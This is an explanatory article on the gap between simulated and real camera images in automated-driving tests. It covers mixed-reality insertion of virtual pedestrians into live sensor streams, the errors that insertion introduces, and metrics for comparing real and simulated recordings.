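# The perception gap between simulated and real cameras in driving-system tests, and whether blending the two sensor streams narrows it

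## What a driving-system test shows the camera

A driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car with little or no help from a person. Developers do much of their testing in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, reports that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that an automated car kills no more people than human drivers do. A software change can make that evidence out of date, and the test drives would expose other road users to the failures the testers are looking for. A simulator can repeat a near-collision as often as needed without hurting anyone.

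The weak point of a simulated driving test is the images the simulator feeds to the car's cameras. A graphics engine draws them, and they differ from photographs of the same street in lighting, texture, noise and background. A system that brakes in time on one kind of image may brake late on the other. One proposed remedy is to drive a real car with its cameras running and insert only the dangerous object, such as a child running into the road, into the live images. Whether this helps depends on which parts of the simulated images differ from real ones.

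### From light to brakes

Light from the sun, street lamps and headlights reflects off a pedestrian's coat, the wet road and parked cars into a real camera's lens. Glare, shadow and weather therefore affect every later step, which is why *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats the physical world as the first layer of the pipeline. A simulator replaces the street with textured three-dimensional models and a set of light sources, and a renderer calculates a colour for each pixel. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) explain in *Camera simulation for robot simulation* that if the renderer follows only one ray of light per pixel, each pixel can hold the colour of only one object, so outlines look hard and jagged. Following more rays softens the outlines but takes more computing time.

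A wide-angle lens distorts shapes near the edge of the frame, and real lenses also produce flare and coloured fringes. Game engines commonly model a pinhole camera, which has no lens and so none of these defects.

The image sensor behind the lens is a grid of elements that measure only brightness. To capture colour, manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of filters, often in the red-green-green-blue Bayer pattern, so that each element records only one of the three colours. The sensor also adds noise. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes real sensor noise as dependent on temperature, motion, lighting and the surface in view, and correlated from one moment to the next. Many simulators instead add plain Gaussian noise of fixed strength.

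An image signal processor then turns the raw mosaic into a picture. It fills in the missing colours from neighbouring elements (demosaicing), which softens edges and makes colours bleed slightly, and it may also remove noise, set the exposure and correct the white balance. Elmquist and colleagues noted in 2022 that off-the-shelf rendering engines often skip these operations. Some simulators offer substitutes. The *Sensors reference* for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use, lists darkened borders, grain, bloom around bright lights, lens flare, depth of field, shutter speed and white balance among its camera settings. CARLA's automatic exposure imitates the way an eye adapts, and its coloured fringing is off by default. Testers have to match all these settings to a particular car's camera themselves.

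Perception software looks for the pedestrian in the image and estimates where they are, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software commands the brakes. In a test with a real car, hydraulics, tyres and asphalt turn that command into deceleration, whereas a simulator calculates the deceleration from a model of the vehicle.

Each substitution can make a simulated test turn out differently from the corresponding real one. Any such difference is called the reality gap. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) divides it into a perception gap, which arises when simulated sensors fail to reproduce real sensor data, and an actuation gap, which arises when a simulated vehicle fails to move as the real one does. Together they produce the behaviour gap, which is the difference in how the driving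 system acts, including its path, braking and crashes.

Aljalbout and colleagues write the perception gap as a formula:

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\;\|\;O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $s$ is a real situation, say a pedestrian 20 metres ahead at dusk. $O_{\text{sim}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$ are the observations that the simulated and the real sensor would produce in it, $D$ is some measure of how dissimilar they are, and $\mathbb{E}_{s}$ averages over real situations. The formula does not specify $D$, and the choice matters a lot because two images may differ in almost every pixel and still lead a detector to the same pedestrian. The survey therefore defines a separate "performance gap", the difference between one system's scores in simulation and in reality. According to the survey, a sufficiently robust system can do equally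 well in both even though the sensor outputs differ. A large perception gap is therefore a reason to suspect a behaviour gap, but it does not establish one.

The design of the driving system also matters. A modular system has separate perception, planning and control parts. In an end-to-end system, a neural network maps sensor data directly to driving commands, though the term is now used more loosely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that many recent end-to-end systems keep internal maps or lists of objects and output a planned path, and count as end-to-end because developers train the whole system around the final driving task. A tester can examine the parts of a modular system separately. If the car hits an obstacle, the tester can give the planner the obstacle's true position and repeat the run. If the car no longer crashes, perception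 was at fault. A network that maps pixels directly to steering has no separate planner to test this way, and anything in the image, including the wall behind the road, may affect its steering. Such a network is also exposed to domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets. A rendered street is a domain shift for a network trained on photographs, however convincing it looks to a person.

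### Why small errors grow when the car drives itself

An open-loop test plays a fixed recording to the driving system and scores its outputs. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs steer the car, and the next image shows the view from the car's new position.

If a slightly odd image leads a system to point the car one degree away from the direction of the lane, then at 15 metres per second the car drifts sideways by about 26 centimetres every second. In an open-loop test, the next frame shows the road from where the human driver was, so the drift never happens and the system starts again from a good position. In a closed-loop test, the next image comes from a car that is off-centre and slightly turned. Human driving rarely produces this view, so the training data contain few examples of it, and the system's next answer is likely to be worse.

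*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests of two steering networks in 50 simulated scenarios, first on recorded images and then with the network steering the car. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The two methods disagreed in 22 scenarios for one network and 17 for the other, and each time the test on recorded images gave the more favourable result.

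Today's much larger models have the same trouble. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, scores a four-second plan made from one recorded frame. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle* that four leading end-to-end models planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully on it. Six models, including those four, passed 36% of turns on average when they had to drive them in photorealistic closed-loop simulators, even though the pass rule was more lenient. One model's plans strayed from a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when they started from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when they started from the model's own. Rendering flaws did not account for the failures that Gao and colleagues studied. They checked this because NAVSIM uses recorded photographs and the closed-loop simulators use rendered reconstructions, so the perception gap could have explained the difference.

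Open-loop scores are still informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving scores on another benchmark. It suggests that the correlation is imperfect partly because of a "snowball effect", in which deviations that are harmless within four seconds can grow into failures over a route of several minutes. Similarly, a visual difference between simulated and real images that is too small to matter in any one image may still put the car in the wrong lane after a few hundred images, and comparing images one at a time cannot rule this out.

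### Which parts of the test are real

Four kinds of test recur in the literature, and they differ in what they leave to the simulator.

| Kind of test | Images that reach the software | Dangerous object | Vehicle motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop (SiL) | Simulated | Virtual | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) | Simulated | Virtual | Real |
| Mixed-reality (MR) | Real, with virtual objects inserted | Virtual | Real |
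| Real driving | Real | Real, or a dummy | Real |

In a ViL test, a real car drives on an empty track while a tracking system reports its position to the simulator. The simulator renders the view from that position, and the car physically brakes for a pedestrian in an entirely synthetic street. This removes much of the actuation gap but leaves the perception gap unchanged. An MR test uses the same tracking, but the simulator draws only the pedestrian, and software overlays it on the live camera image. The road, light and sensor noise are then real, but some of the perception gap remains in the part of the image the car has to react to, because the pedestrian is still synthetic.

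Papers use these labels inconsistently. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) call their testbed mixed-reality in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, but it feeds camera and laser data from CARLA to small physical robots, which makes it ViL by the definitions in the table. Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-on-Wheels*, call their method "vehicle-in-loop", but it inserts virtual road users into real camera images, which is MR. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 mapping study that such labels "do not uniquely specify which components are simulated or real". They instead classify each experiment by six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's own position, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer running the software. When two papers with the same label report conflicting results, these components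 are the first thing to compare.

"Mixing" is also ambiguous. In MR, it means sensor-level mixing, which combines real and synthetic content in the camera image or point cloud (the set of three-dimensional points that a laser scanner returns) before the perception software processes it. Insertion means placing a synthetic object into a real image or point cloud.

Developers also train networks on a mix of real and rendered images. Aljalbout and colleagues list this "sim-real co-training" among the ways of getting robots to work outside the simulator. It changes the system under test but doesn't make the test more realistic, and a network trained on both kinds of image may still be tested on purely synthetic ones.

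The other practice that people confuse with sensor-level mixing bypasses the cameras. Perception software normally turns sensor signals into an object list, which *PEM* (2023), a paper on modelling perception errors, describes as usually a noisy version of the true world. A tester can write a virtual pedestrian straight into that list while a real car drives on a track. Some authors call this arrangement "prototype-in-the-loop", according to *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations in a Scenario-Based Test Approach* (2019). Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception*. Real cars on their track broadcast their positions and detections by radio every 100 milliseconds, and virtual cars join the same exchange of messages. Both methods suit tests of planning or of cooperation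 between vehicles. Neither can show whether a camera would have detected the virtual road user, because that road user never appears in the camera's images. An end-to-end network that takes only images also has no input for an object list.

### Passing wrongly and failing wrongly

A test ends in a pass or a fail, and the reality gap can make either result wrong. For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian who has stepped onto the road at dusk. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop.

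In the simulator, the pedestrian has crisp edges and stands out against a plain background. The software detects them at 35 metres and the car stops with room to spare, so the system passes the test. On the real street, the pedestrian's coat is dark and the sensor noise is heavy. The software doesn't detect them until 18 metres, and the car hits them at about 22 km/h. The simulated test therefore gives false confidence in a system that fails in reality.

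The distances could also be reversed. The software might not detect a badly lit simulated figure with a flat, doll-like texture until 18 metres, but detect a real person on the street at 35. The system would then fail the simulated test but pass in reality, which is a false alarm. Lambertenghi and colleagues got both kinds of wrong verdict from fully simulated tests of one scale car.

False confidence is usually more dangerous than a false alarm because nothing prompts anyone to look again. After a failed test, engineers check the recording, and repeating the test on a track with a dummy will often expose the simulator's mistake. A passed test is filed as evidence of safety, and the error may not be discovered until the car is on a public road. But false alarms waste engineering time, and a team that tunes its detector until it catches the simulator's doll-like figure may end up with a car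 that brakes for shadows.

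## How virtual objects are inserted into a live sensor stream

A mixed-reality test uses real images of the street, but inserting virtual objects can introduce errors that make the test result wrong. In the dusk test, for example, the inserted pedestrian may be in the wrong place, be lit incorrectly, show through a parked van, or appear too late.

### From radio messages to pixels

An early version of the technique added virtual vehicles through radio messages and left the camera images unchanged. In June 2017, engineers at the University of Michigan began to surround a real car with virtual traffic at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* (2019), the car radioed its position, speed and heading ten times a second, and a traffic simulator moved a virtual copy of the car to match. Roadside transmitters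 also sent the car the same kind of message about every simulated vehicle. The engineers used this system to present the car with a virtual train at a level crossing and a virtual driver running a red light.

*Pedestrian in the Loop* (2018) proposed testing pedestrian collision avoidance with augmented reality, which overlays virtual objects on the real world. In 2021 Hildebrandt and Elbaum introduced "world-in-the-loop simulation", which merges simulated and real sensor data in proportions the tester chooses. Their project page at LESS Lab gives the example of a simulated gate added to a real drone's live camera image, which the drone can hit without being damaged.

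Genevois, Horel and colleagues, in *Augmented Reality on LiDAR data* (2022), inserted virtual objects into the point clouds from a car's laser scanner, or lidar. Sim-on-Wheels (2023) inserted them into camera images, with much more attention to light and shadow. Liu, Xiang and colleagues, in *An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform* (2024), used both kinds of insertion on a full-size car, and Lambertenghi and colleagues did the same on their scale car in 2025. *LiDAR-Based Augmented Reality for the Development of Test Scenarios on Safety* describes a lidar insertion interface for an autonomous shunting locomotive.

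### Tracking the car and placing the virtual camera

Every insertion starts from the car's pose, meaning its position and heading. Shen and colleagues obtained it from inertial sensors and satellite positioning, with correction signals to make the position more precise. Lambertenghi and colleagues tracked the scale car with four infrared cameras that located reflective markers 100 times a second. When they measured two markers 240 millimetres apart, the system was off by 0.4 millimetres on average.

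The simulator moves a virtual copy of the car to the real car's measured pose. Ahmad and colleagues use the same step for their fully synthetic images. They turn off the copy's physics in CARLA and teleport it to each new position, so the simulator never calculates a motion that contradicts the real one. The copy carries a virtual camera with the same mounting, viewing angle and focal length as the real camera.

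In mixed reality, the virtual world can be nearly empty apart from the inserted objects. In *Carrying Out the First Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, Régnier, Boudali and colleagues report on track tests of the lidar method with a Renault Zoé in February 2023. Their virtual world contained only a copy of the car and the vehicles to be inserted, with no ground plane, so they could move to a new site without modelling it first.

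How far a pose error displaces the pedestrian follows from the geometry of a pinhole camera. An object $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears at horizontal position

$$u = c + f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where $c$ is the image centre and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the tracking system places the car $\delta$ metres too far to one side, the object shifts by $f\delta/Z$ pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5-centimetre error moves a pedestrian 5 pixels at 10 metres and only 1 pixel at 50 metres.

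A heading error rotates the whole virtual view, so it shifts objects near the image centre by about $f\tan\theta$ pixels at any distance, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $\theta$ is the heading error. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-degree error shifts them by about 9 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide fills 50 pixels at 10 metres but only 10 pixels at 50 metres, so this shift is about a fifth of the pedestrian's width at the shorter distance and almost the full width at the longer one. For distant hazards, testers therefore gain more from measuring the car's heading accurately than from another centimetre of positional accuracy.

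Vertical errors can be worse because the position of a person's feet in the image indicates how far away the person is. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the ground 50 metres ahead appears 30 pixels below the horizon. If hard braking dips the car's nose by half a degree and the tracking system misses it, the real street moves up 9 pixels in the image while a virtual pedestrian placed at 50 metres does not move. The pedestrian's feet then appear to touch the road 39 metres away, and this error occurs during the manoeuvre the test is supposed to measure.

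A steady error of a few pixels may do little harm, since it only places the virtual pedestrian slightly to one side. Jitter is more troublesome because it can look like movement. If the car's measured position jumps 5 centimetres sideways between two images taken 50 milliseconds apart, a stationary pedestrian appears to move at 1 metre per second, and planning software may predict that the pedestrian is about to cross. Satellite positions do wander like this. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Mcity engineers had to lock the simulated car in place whenever the real one stopped, to keep it from drifting.

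Position errors matter more on small vehicles because their obstacles are closer. *MMRHP* (2025), which describes a miniature mixed-reality platform, reports a position error of about 10 millimetres. With the same 1,000-pixel focal length, that error shifts an obstacle one metre away by 10 pixels. The lens can cause misalignment even when tracking is perfect. On the scale car, inserted obstacles lined up worse towards the sides of the image, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to lens distortion and imperfect calibration.

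### Blending the figure into the photograph

The renderer draws only the pedestrian and outputs four numbers for each pixel: red, green, blue and an opacity, $\alpha$. The opacity is 1 inside the figure, 0 outside it, and somewhere in between on the outline, where the figure covers only part of a pixel. Software then combines the synthetic colour $S$ with the real colour $R$:

$$I = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)R$$

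Suppose a dark coat covers a quarter of a pixel and a pale wall behind it fills the rest. If the coat has a red value of 60 and the wall has 180, the pixel's red value is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 180 = 150. Green and blue are calculated the same way. A pixel entirely inside the coat gets a red value of 60, and a pixel showing only the wall keeps its value from the photograph.

The blended value of 150 is slightly too low. Cameras store brightness on a nonlinear scale that gives more steps to dark tones, but light adds linearly. If the scale follows the common power law with exponent 2.2, a real camera would record about 160 for the same mixture of coat and wall. Blending the stored values directly therefore gives a dark figure a rim that is slightly too dark. Converting both images to linear brightness before blending, and back afterwards, removes this error.

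Sharpness is harder to match. The camera's lens and demosaicing step spread the edge of a real coat over several pixels, whereas a rendered edge may change from coat to wall within one. A person might not notice the difference, but a neural network could use it as a cue. If this helps a detector find the virtual pedestrian earlier than it would find a real one, the test will overstate how well it detects real pedestrians.

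### Deciding what hides what

Opacity doesn't encode distance, so blending alone draws a virtual pedestrian in front of everything in the camera image, including a van parked between the pedestrian and the car. The camera overlay that Lambertenghi and colleagues describe works this way, which is not a problem as long as no real object stands in front of the virtual one.

For the scale car's depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour, they keep the nearer of the real and virtual values:

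$$D = \min(D_{\text{real}}, D_{\text{virtual}})$$

Each pixel shows whichever object is nearer. If the van is 8 metres away and the pedestrian 12, the pixel shows the van. If the pedestrian stands in front of a wall 20 metres away, it shows the pedestrian. Shen and colleagues apply the same comparison to colour images. They compare each pixel's rendered depth with the depth from a stereo camera, and show the virtual object only where it is nearer.

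The depth of a virtual object is exact, but the depth of the real scene comes from a sensor and can be wrong. A stereo camera estimates depth by matching small patches between a left and a right image. At the edge of a real van in front of a wall, a patch contains some of each, and the matching may give a strip of wall the depth of the van. If a virtual pedestrian then steps out from behind the van, that strip of wall hides part of the pedestrian. If the matching instead gives a strip of the van the depth of the wall, part of the pedestrian is drawn over the van.

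Thin objects cause a different failure. At 20 metres, a signpost 5 centimetres wide covers only 2.5 pixels of an image with a 1,000-pixel focal length. The stereo matching may miss the post and assign its pixels the depth of the wall behind it. If a virtual pedestrian stands between the post and the wall, the software then draws the pedestrian in front of the post instead of behind it. Railings and wire fences can cause the same error across a large part of the pedestrian.

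The depth sensor sometimes returns no reading, because glass, glossy paint and plain surfaces can prevent a measurement and distant objects may be out of range. The sensor on the scale car reached 5 metres. The software still has to store a number for these pixels. If it stores zero, the nearest-value rule places a real surface right at the lens, which erases the virtual pedestrian at those pixels. If it stores a very large number, the pedestrian appears in front of whatever is really there.

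Stereo errors also grow quickly with distance. If the two lenses are $b$ metres apart and the matching is off by $\varepsilon$ pixels, the depth error is roughly

$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2\,\varepsilon}{f\,b}$$

With lenses 12 centimetres apart, the same focal length and a quarter-pixel matching error, the depth estimate is off by about 20 centimetres at 10 metres and 1.9 metres at 30 metres. A virtual pedestrian one metre behind a van 30 metres away could therefore flicker in and out of view. Tests with hidden pedestrians are especially sensitive to this error because their difficulty depends on when the pedestrian first becomes visible. The test is too easy if the pedestrian appears too early, and a car that would have stopped on a real street can fail if the pedestrian appears too late.

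Lidar insertion needs the same decision for each laser beam. A virtual lidar on the copy of the car scans the virtual objects, and software merges its points with the real ones. The software must also remove some real points, because a real beam aimed at a virtual truck passes through to the wall behind it. Liu and colleagues look for free space in the real point cloud, put the object there and delete the real points it hides. They assume the stretch of road where the object goes is empty. Régnier and colleagues require real objects to hide virtual ones, as well as the reverse.

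Leftover points would have been a serious error on the Zoé. Its perception software divides the surroundings into cells and estimates whether each is occupied, free or unknown. A beam that seems to pass through the truck and hit the wall is evidence that the truck's cells are free.

When a car has several kinds of sensor, a virtual object must appear consistently in the data from each, because software that combines the data might reject a pedestrian who appears in the camera images but not in the lidar data. Liu and colleagues built a platform that inserts virtual objects into camera and lidar data and into the object lists that some sensors output. Injection devices then send the altered data to the car's computer. The computers draw so much power that the team mounted two generators behind the car.

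### Light and shadow

A figure in the right place still looks wrong if its lighting differs from the street's. Shen and colleagues model outdoor light as two sources, the sky and the sun, and infer their settings from the weather, the car's location and the time of day. For each visible point on the object, they calculate the light $L$ that reaches the camera. In simplified notation:

$$L = L_{\text{sky}} + L_{\text{sun}}\; r\,\cos\phi$$

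$L_{\text{sky}}$ is the ambient light of the sky, $L_{\text{sun}}$ is the direct sunlight, and $\phi$ is the angle between the direction of the sun and the direction the surface faces. The cosine of $\phi$ is 1 where the surface faces the sun directly, 0.5 where it is turned 60 degrees away, and 0 where the light grazes it. The shoulder nearest the sun is therefore bright, while the far side of the coat receives only sky light.

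The factor $r$ describes how much sunlight the surface reflects towards the camera. It is the sum of a diffuse part, which scatters light in all directions, and a specular part, which produces highlights like those on car paint. Sim-on-Wheels computes the highlights with the Cook–Torrance model, which treats a surface as a mass of microscopic mirrors. These mirrors line up on a smooth surface, giving a small, sharp highlight, but point in many directions on a rough one, which spreads the highlight out. Each object's textures specify its colour, its roughness and how metallic it is.

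The software creates shadows with two-pass shadow mapping. In the first pass, it renders the scene from the sun's direction and records the distance to the nearest surface along each line of sight. In the second, it renders the scene from the camera and calculates how far each visible point is from the sun. If the first pass recorded a shorter distance along the same line, something is blocking the sun, and the point is in shadow. The recorded distances form a grid, which would give the shadows jagged edges, so the software samples several scattered points around each location to smooth the edges.

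The two-source model works best on an open test track in daylight. It has no street lamps or headlights, so it could not light the dusk test properly. It also leaves out buildings unless the tester adds them to the virtual scene. A virtual pedestrian standing in the shadow of a real building would therefore be lit by full virtual sunlight, and their own shadow would darken asphalt that was already in shade. Adding the building would fix this, but the tester would lose the convenience of not having to model the site.

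The formula also leaves out light that bounces from one object to another. A virtual pedestrian standing beside a red van gets no red tint on its coat and isn't reflected in wet asphalt or shop windows, as a real pedestrian would be. Shen and colleagues compared photographs of real objects with virtual copies of those objects and found small differences in shading, sunlight and the shape of shadows.

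### What the real camera would have added

The virtual pedestrian is added after the real camera has produced the image, so the camera's lens, sensor and image signal processor affect how the street looks but not how the pedestrian looks.

Some of the resulting differences affect the whole image. A real oncoming van with its headlights on would make the camera reduce its exposure, which would darken the rest of the street, and the headlights might cause lens flare. Neither happens with a virtual van because no light from it enters the lens. Software would have to adjust the entire image to reproduce these effects, and brightening or darkening an image afterwards does not recover detail that the sensor failed to record.

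Noise, motion blur and out-of-focus blur are easier to imitate because the software can apply them to the inserted object alone. A person running across the road at 3 metres per second, 10 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moves 15 pixels between frames at 20 frames per second. If the shutter stays open for a fifth of that interval, a real camera blurs the person over 3 pixels, whereas an ordinary overlay leaves them sharp.

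*Blind Augmentation* (Prakash, Walton et al., 2025) estimates blur and noise from the live video itself, without test charts or information about the camera. The software removes both from an image, then adds blur back at different strengths until the result matches the original. This gives estimates of how long the shutter was open and how blur changes with depth. The software also measures the noise it removed and relates the noise's strength to the brightness of the image. It then applies the same blur and noise to the virtual object, adding the noise last so that the blur doesn't smooth it away.

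On an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the estimates took about 36 milliseconds for noise, 0.24 seconds for motion blur and 0.9 seconds for focus. That is too slow to run on every image, but the settings only need updating when the camera or the scene changes. Once the settings were known, a headset demonstration ran at 45 images per second. The method assumes that the object's position and lighting are already correct, and the researchers designed it for augmented reality, so it is unclear how much it would change a driving system's response.

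### The cost of delay

Tracking, drawing and blending take time, so the virtual object may not match the moment the camera took the photograph, and the finished image reaches the driving software late.

A timing mismatch between the photograph and the virtual view matters most when the car turns. At 20 degrees per second, a car turns one degree in 50 milliseconds. If the virtual view is 50 milliseconds older than the photograph, the pedestrian is about 17 pixels out of place, even if both pose measurements were perfect when made. When the car drives straight at 25 metres per second, the same mismatch causes a distance error of 1.25 metres, which changes the height of a pedestrian 50 metres away by only about 1 pixel. The software can avoid most of the error by recording when each photograph was taken and rendering the object for the car's pose at that time. On the Zoé, the virtual world advances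 each time a real sensor message arrives.

On the scale car, the mixing software ran at 50 hertz, faster than the camera and lidar, which each delivered 20 images a second. A new photograph therefore waited at most 20 milliseconds for the next mixing cycle. Lambertenghi and colleagues also measured about 12.5 milliseconds per image for the simulator, 15 for the end-to-end network and 20 for the modular system. The car received a command about every 50 milliseconds, so the sensors limited the command rate and insertion did not reduce it. These figures describe how often each part can run, not how long a photograph takes to become a steering command.

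Shen and colleagues timed that longer chain on a full-size electric car, from the moment the camera took an image to the resulting command. Times in the table are in milliseconds.

| What was running | Insertion | Driving software | Camera streaming and messages | Total | Insertion's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion only | 63.5 | – | 212.8 | 276.3 | 23% |
| With end-to-end network | 71.5 | 102.5 | 214.4 | 388.4 | 18% |
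| With modular system | 98.4 | 129.5 | 227.3 | 455.2 | 22% |

On recorded data, with nothing else running, insertion took 43.5 milliseconds. It was slower on the car because the hardware drivers, message handling, driving software and controller used some of the computer's resources. The researchers suggest adding a second graphics processor to reduce the delay. They report that insertion increased the delay by 18–21%, but those percentages are insertion's share of the total delay. Subtracting the insertion time from the two totals measured with driving software leaves 317 and 357 milliseconds, so insertion lengthened the delay by 23% and 28%.

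At 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h, a car travels about 2.5 metres in 98 milliseconds. Suppose it brakes at 7 metres per second squared and, without the delay, would stop just short of the pedestrian. If it starts braking 2.5 metres later, it hits them at about 21 km/h. This collision is a false alarm because the insertion equipment caused it. At the 2 metres per second that the modular system in Sim-on-Wheels aimed for, the same delay adds only 20 centimetres. The camera system that Liu and colleagues built adds about 100 milliseconds, during which a car travels 2.1 metres at 75 km/h, the speed of their emergency-braking tests.

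Testers cannot always correct for the insertion delay by subtracting a fixed distance from the result, because the delay affects the whole image. Lane markings arrive late, so steering suffers as well as braking. The effect of added delay may also be abrupt. The *MMRHP* platform already had a delay of about 45 milliseconds, and when its developers added more, the performance of Autoware, an open-source driving system, dropped sharply at an extra 40 milliseconds.

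One remedy is to give every test the same delay. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the driving software on the same external workstation in all four kinds of test, including the real drives, so that the delays would be comparable. Another is to have the driving system predict its commands in advance. The end-to-end network in Sim-on-Wheels predicted the brake command 0.2 seconds ahead to allow for delays in both the insertion and the driving software. But a system that compensates for the test equipment's delay will act slightly too early without that equipment, so its developers have to readjust it before it drives on a real road.

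## Paired recordings of real and simulated scenes

The most direct way to measure the perception gap is to film a real scene, build a copy of it in a simulator, film the copy from the same position and compare the two recordings. Testers can compare the images themselves, or run the same detector on both recordings and compare its detections. A simulator may do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

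### Comparing the images

The simplest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between matching pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the images are closer. Both measures give every pixel equal weight, whether it shows sky or a pedestrian, and PSNR drops sharply if the copy is misaligned by a pixel or two, even when everything in it looks right.

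The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, $x$ and $y$, by their brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows. Like PSNR, the score does not account for which object a window shows.

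Suppose a grey photograph of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels shows a pedestrian 14 pixels wide and 52 tall, about the size of a person 35 metres away. The pedestrian is 53 brightness steps darker than the wall behind. In one copy of the photograph, every pixel is one step brighter, which nobody would notice. In another, the only change is that the pedestrian has been replaced by more wall. The squared errors add up to 2.07 million in the brighter copy (one for each pixel) and 2.04 million in the copy without the pedestrian (728 pixels times 53 squared), so both have a PSNR of about 48 decibels, an excellent score. A detector will almost certainly treat the brighter copy like the original, but the other copy has no pedestrian to detect. SSIM hardly helps, because with the usual windows of 11 by 11 pixels, fewer than one window in a thousand touches the pedestrian, and the copy without them still scores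 about 0.999.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures the distance between its internal responses. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which images look alike. A low LPIPS distance therefore predicts that a person would find the images similar, but the car's detector is a different network and may react to noise or edges that people overlook.

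The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images instead of matched pairs. A network turns every image into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those lists for the real images ($r$) and the simulated ones ($s$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

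Shuffling the simulated images would not change the FID. The score can show that a simulator's streets generally look like real ones, but not whether the pedestrian in a particular frame is in the right place.

He, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments in *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Images for Camera Object Detection Model*. Their synthetic images of static scenes were already high quality, but the objects in dynamic scenes still needed work. They advise against relying on image quality alone when improving a simulator, and consider it more important that the simulation be trustworthy enough for the test at hand.

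### Comparing what a detector finds

A detector draws a box around each object it finds. Testers compare this box with the correct one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives the intersection over union (IoU). If the correct box around a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and the detector's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 40 columns of pixels and cover 60, so the IoU is 0.67. That counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.5 and as a miss at 0.7. IoU doesn't distinguish a sideways error from an error at the feet, which changes the pedestrian's apparent distance.

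Each detection also has a confidence value, and testers count only detections above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of objects in the scene that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean AP over several kinds of object. A perfect detector has an AP of 1, or 100%.

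Average precision (AP) depends on how many objects the detector misses but not on which ones, so it may be the same whether the detector misses a parked car or a child directly in front of the vehicle. The detector can also score equally on the real and simulated recordings while missing different objects in each. If it finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in both, it may have missed the same ten people both times or a different ten each time. Testers can check this by comparing paired recordings frame by frame, but not from an average score for each recording.

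### Five drives rebuilt in a game engine

KITTI is a widely used collection of driving videos recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany, mostly in sunshine. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, rebuilt five of these videos in the Unity game engine and called the result Virtual KITTI. They took the positions of the cars and the camera from KITTI's measurements, placed buildings, trees and side roads by hand, and adjusted the sun until the brightness and shadows resembled the originals. Each reconstruction took about one person-day. They concluded that detectors trained on real images behave similarly on the real and simulated videos, and that the gap is small.

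Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) re-rendered the same five scenes for *Virtual KITTI 2* with better lighting and materials, leaving the geometry and the cars' paths unchanged. They tested a detector trained on real images, together with a tracker that follows each car from frame to frame, on the real videos and both sets of clones. The main score was multi-object tracking accuracy, which starts at 100% and falls with every missed car, false detection and confusion between cars. The average was 91.5% on the real videos and 91.2% on the new clones. In the comparison with the old clones, the real and virtual scores were both 90.1%.

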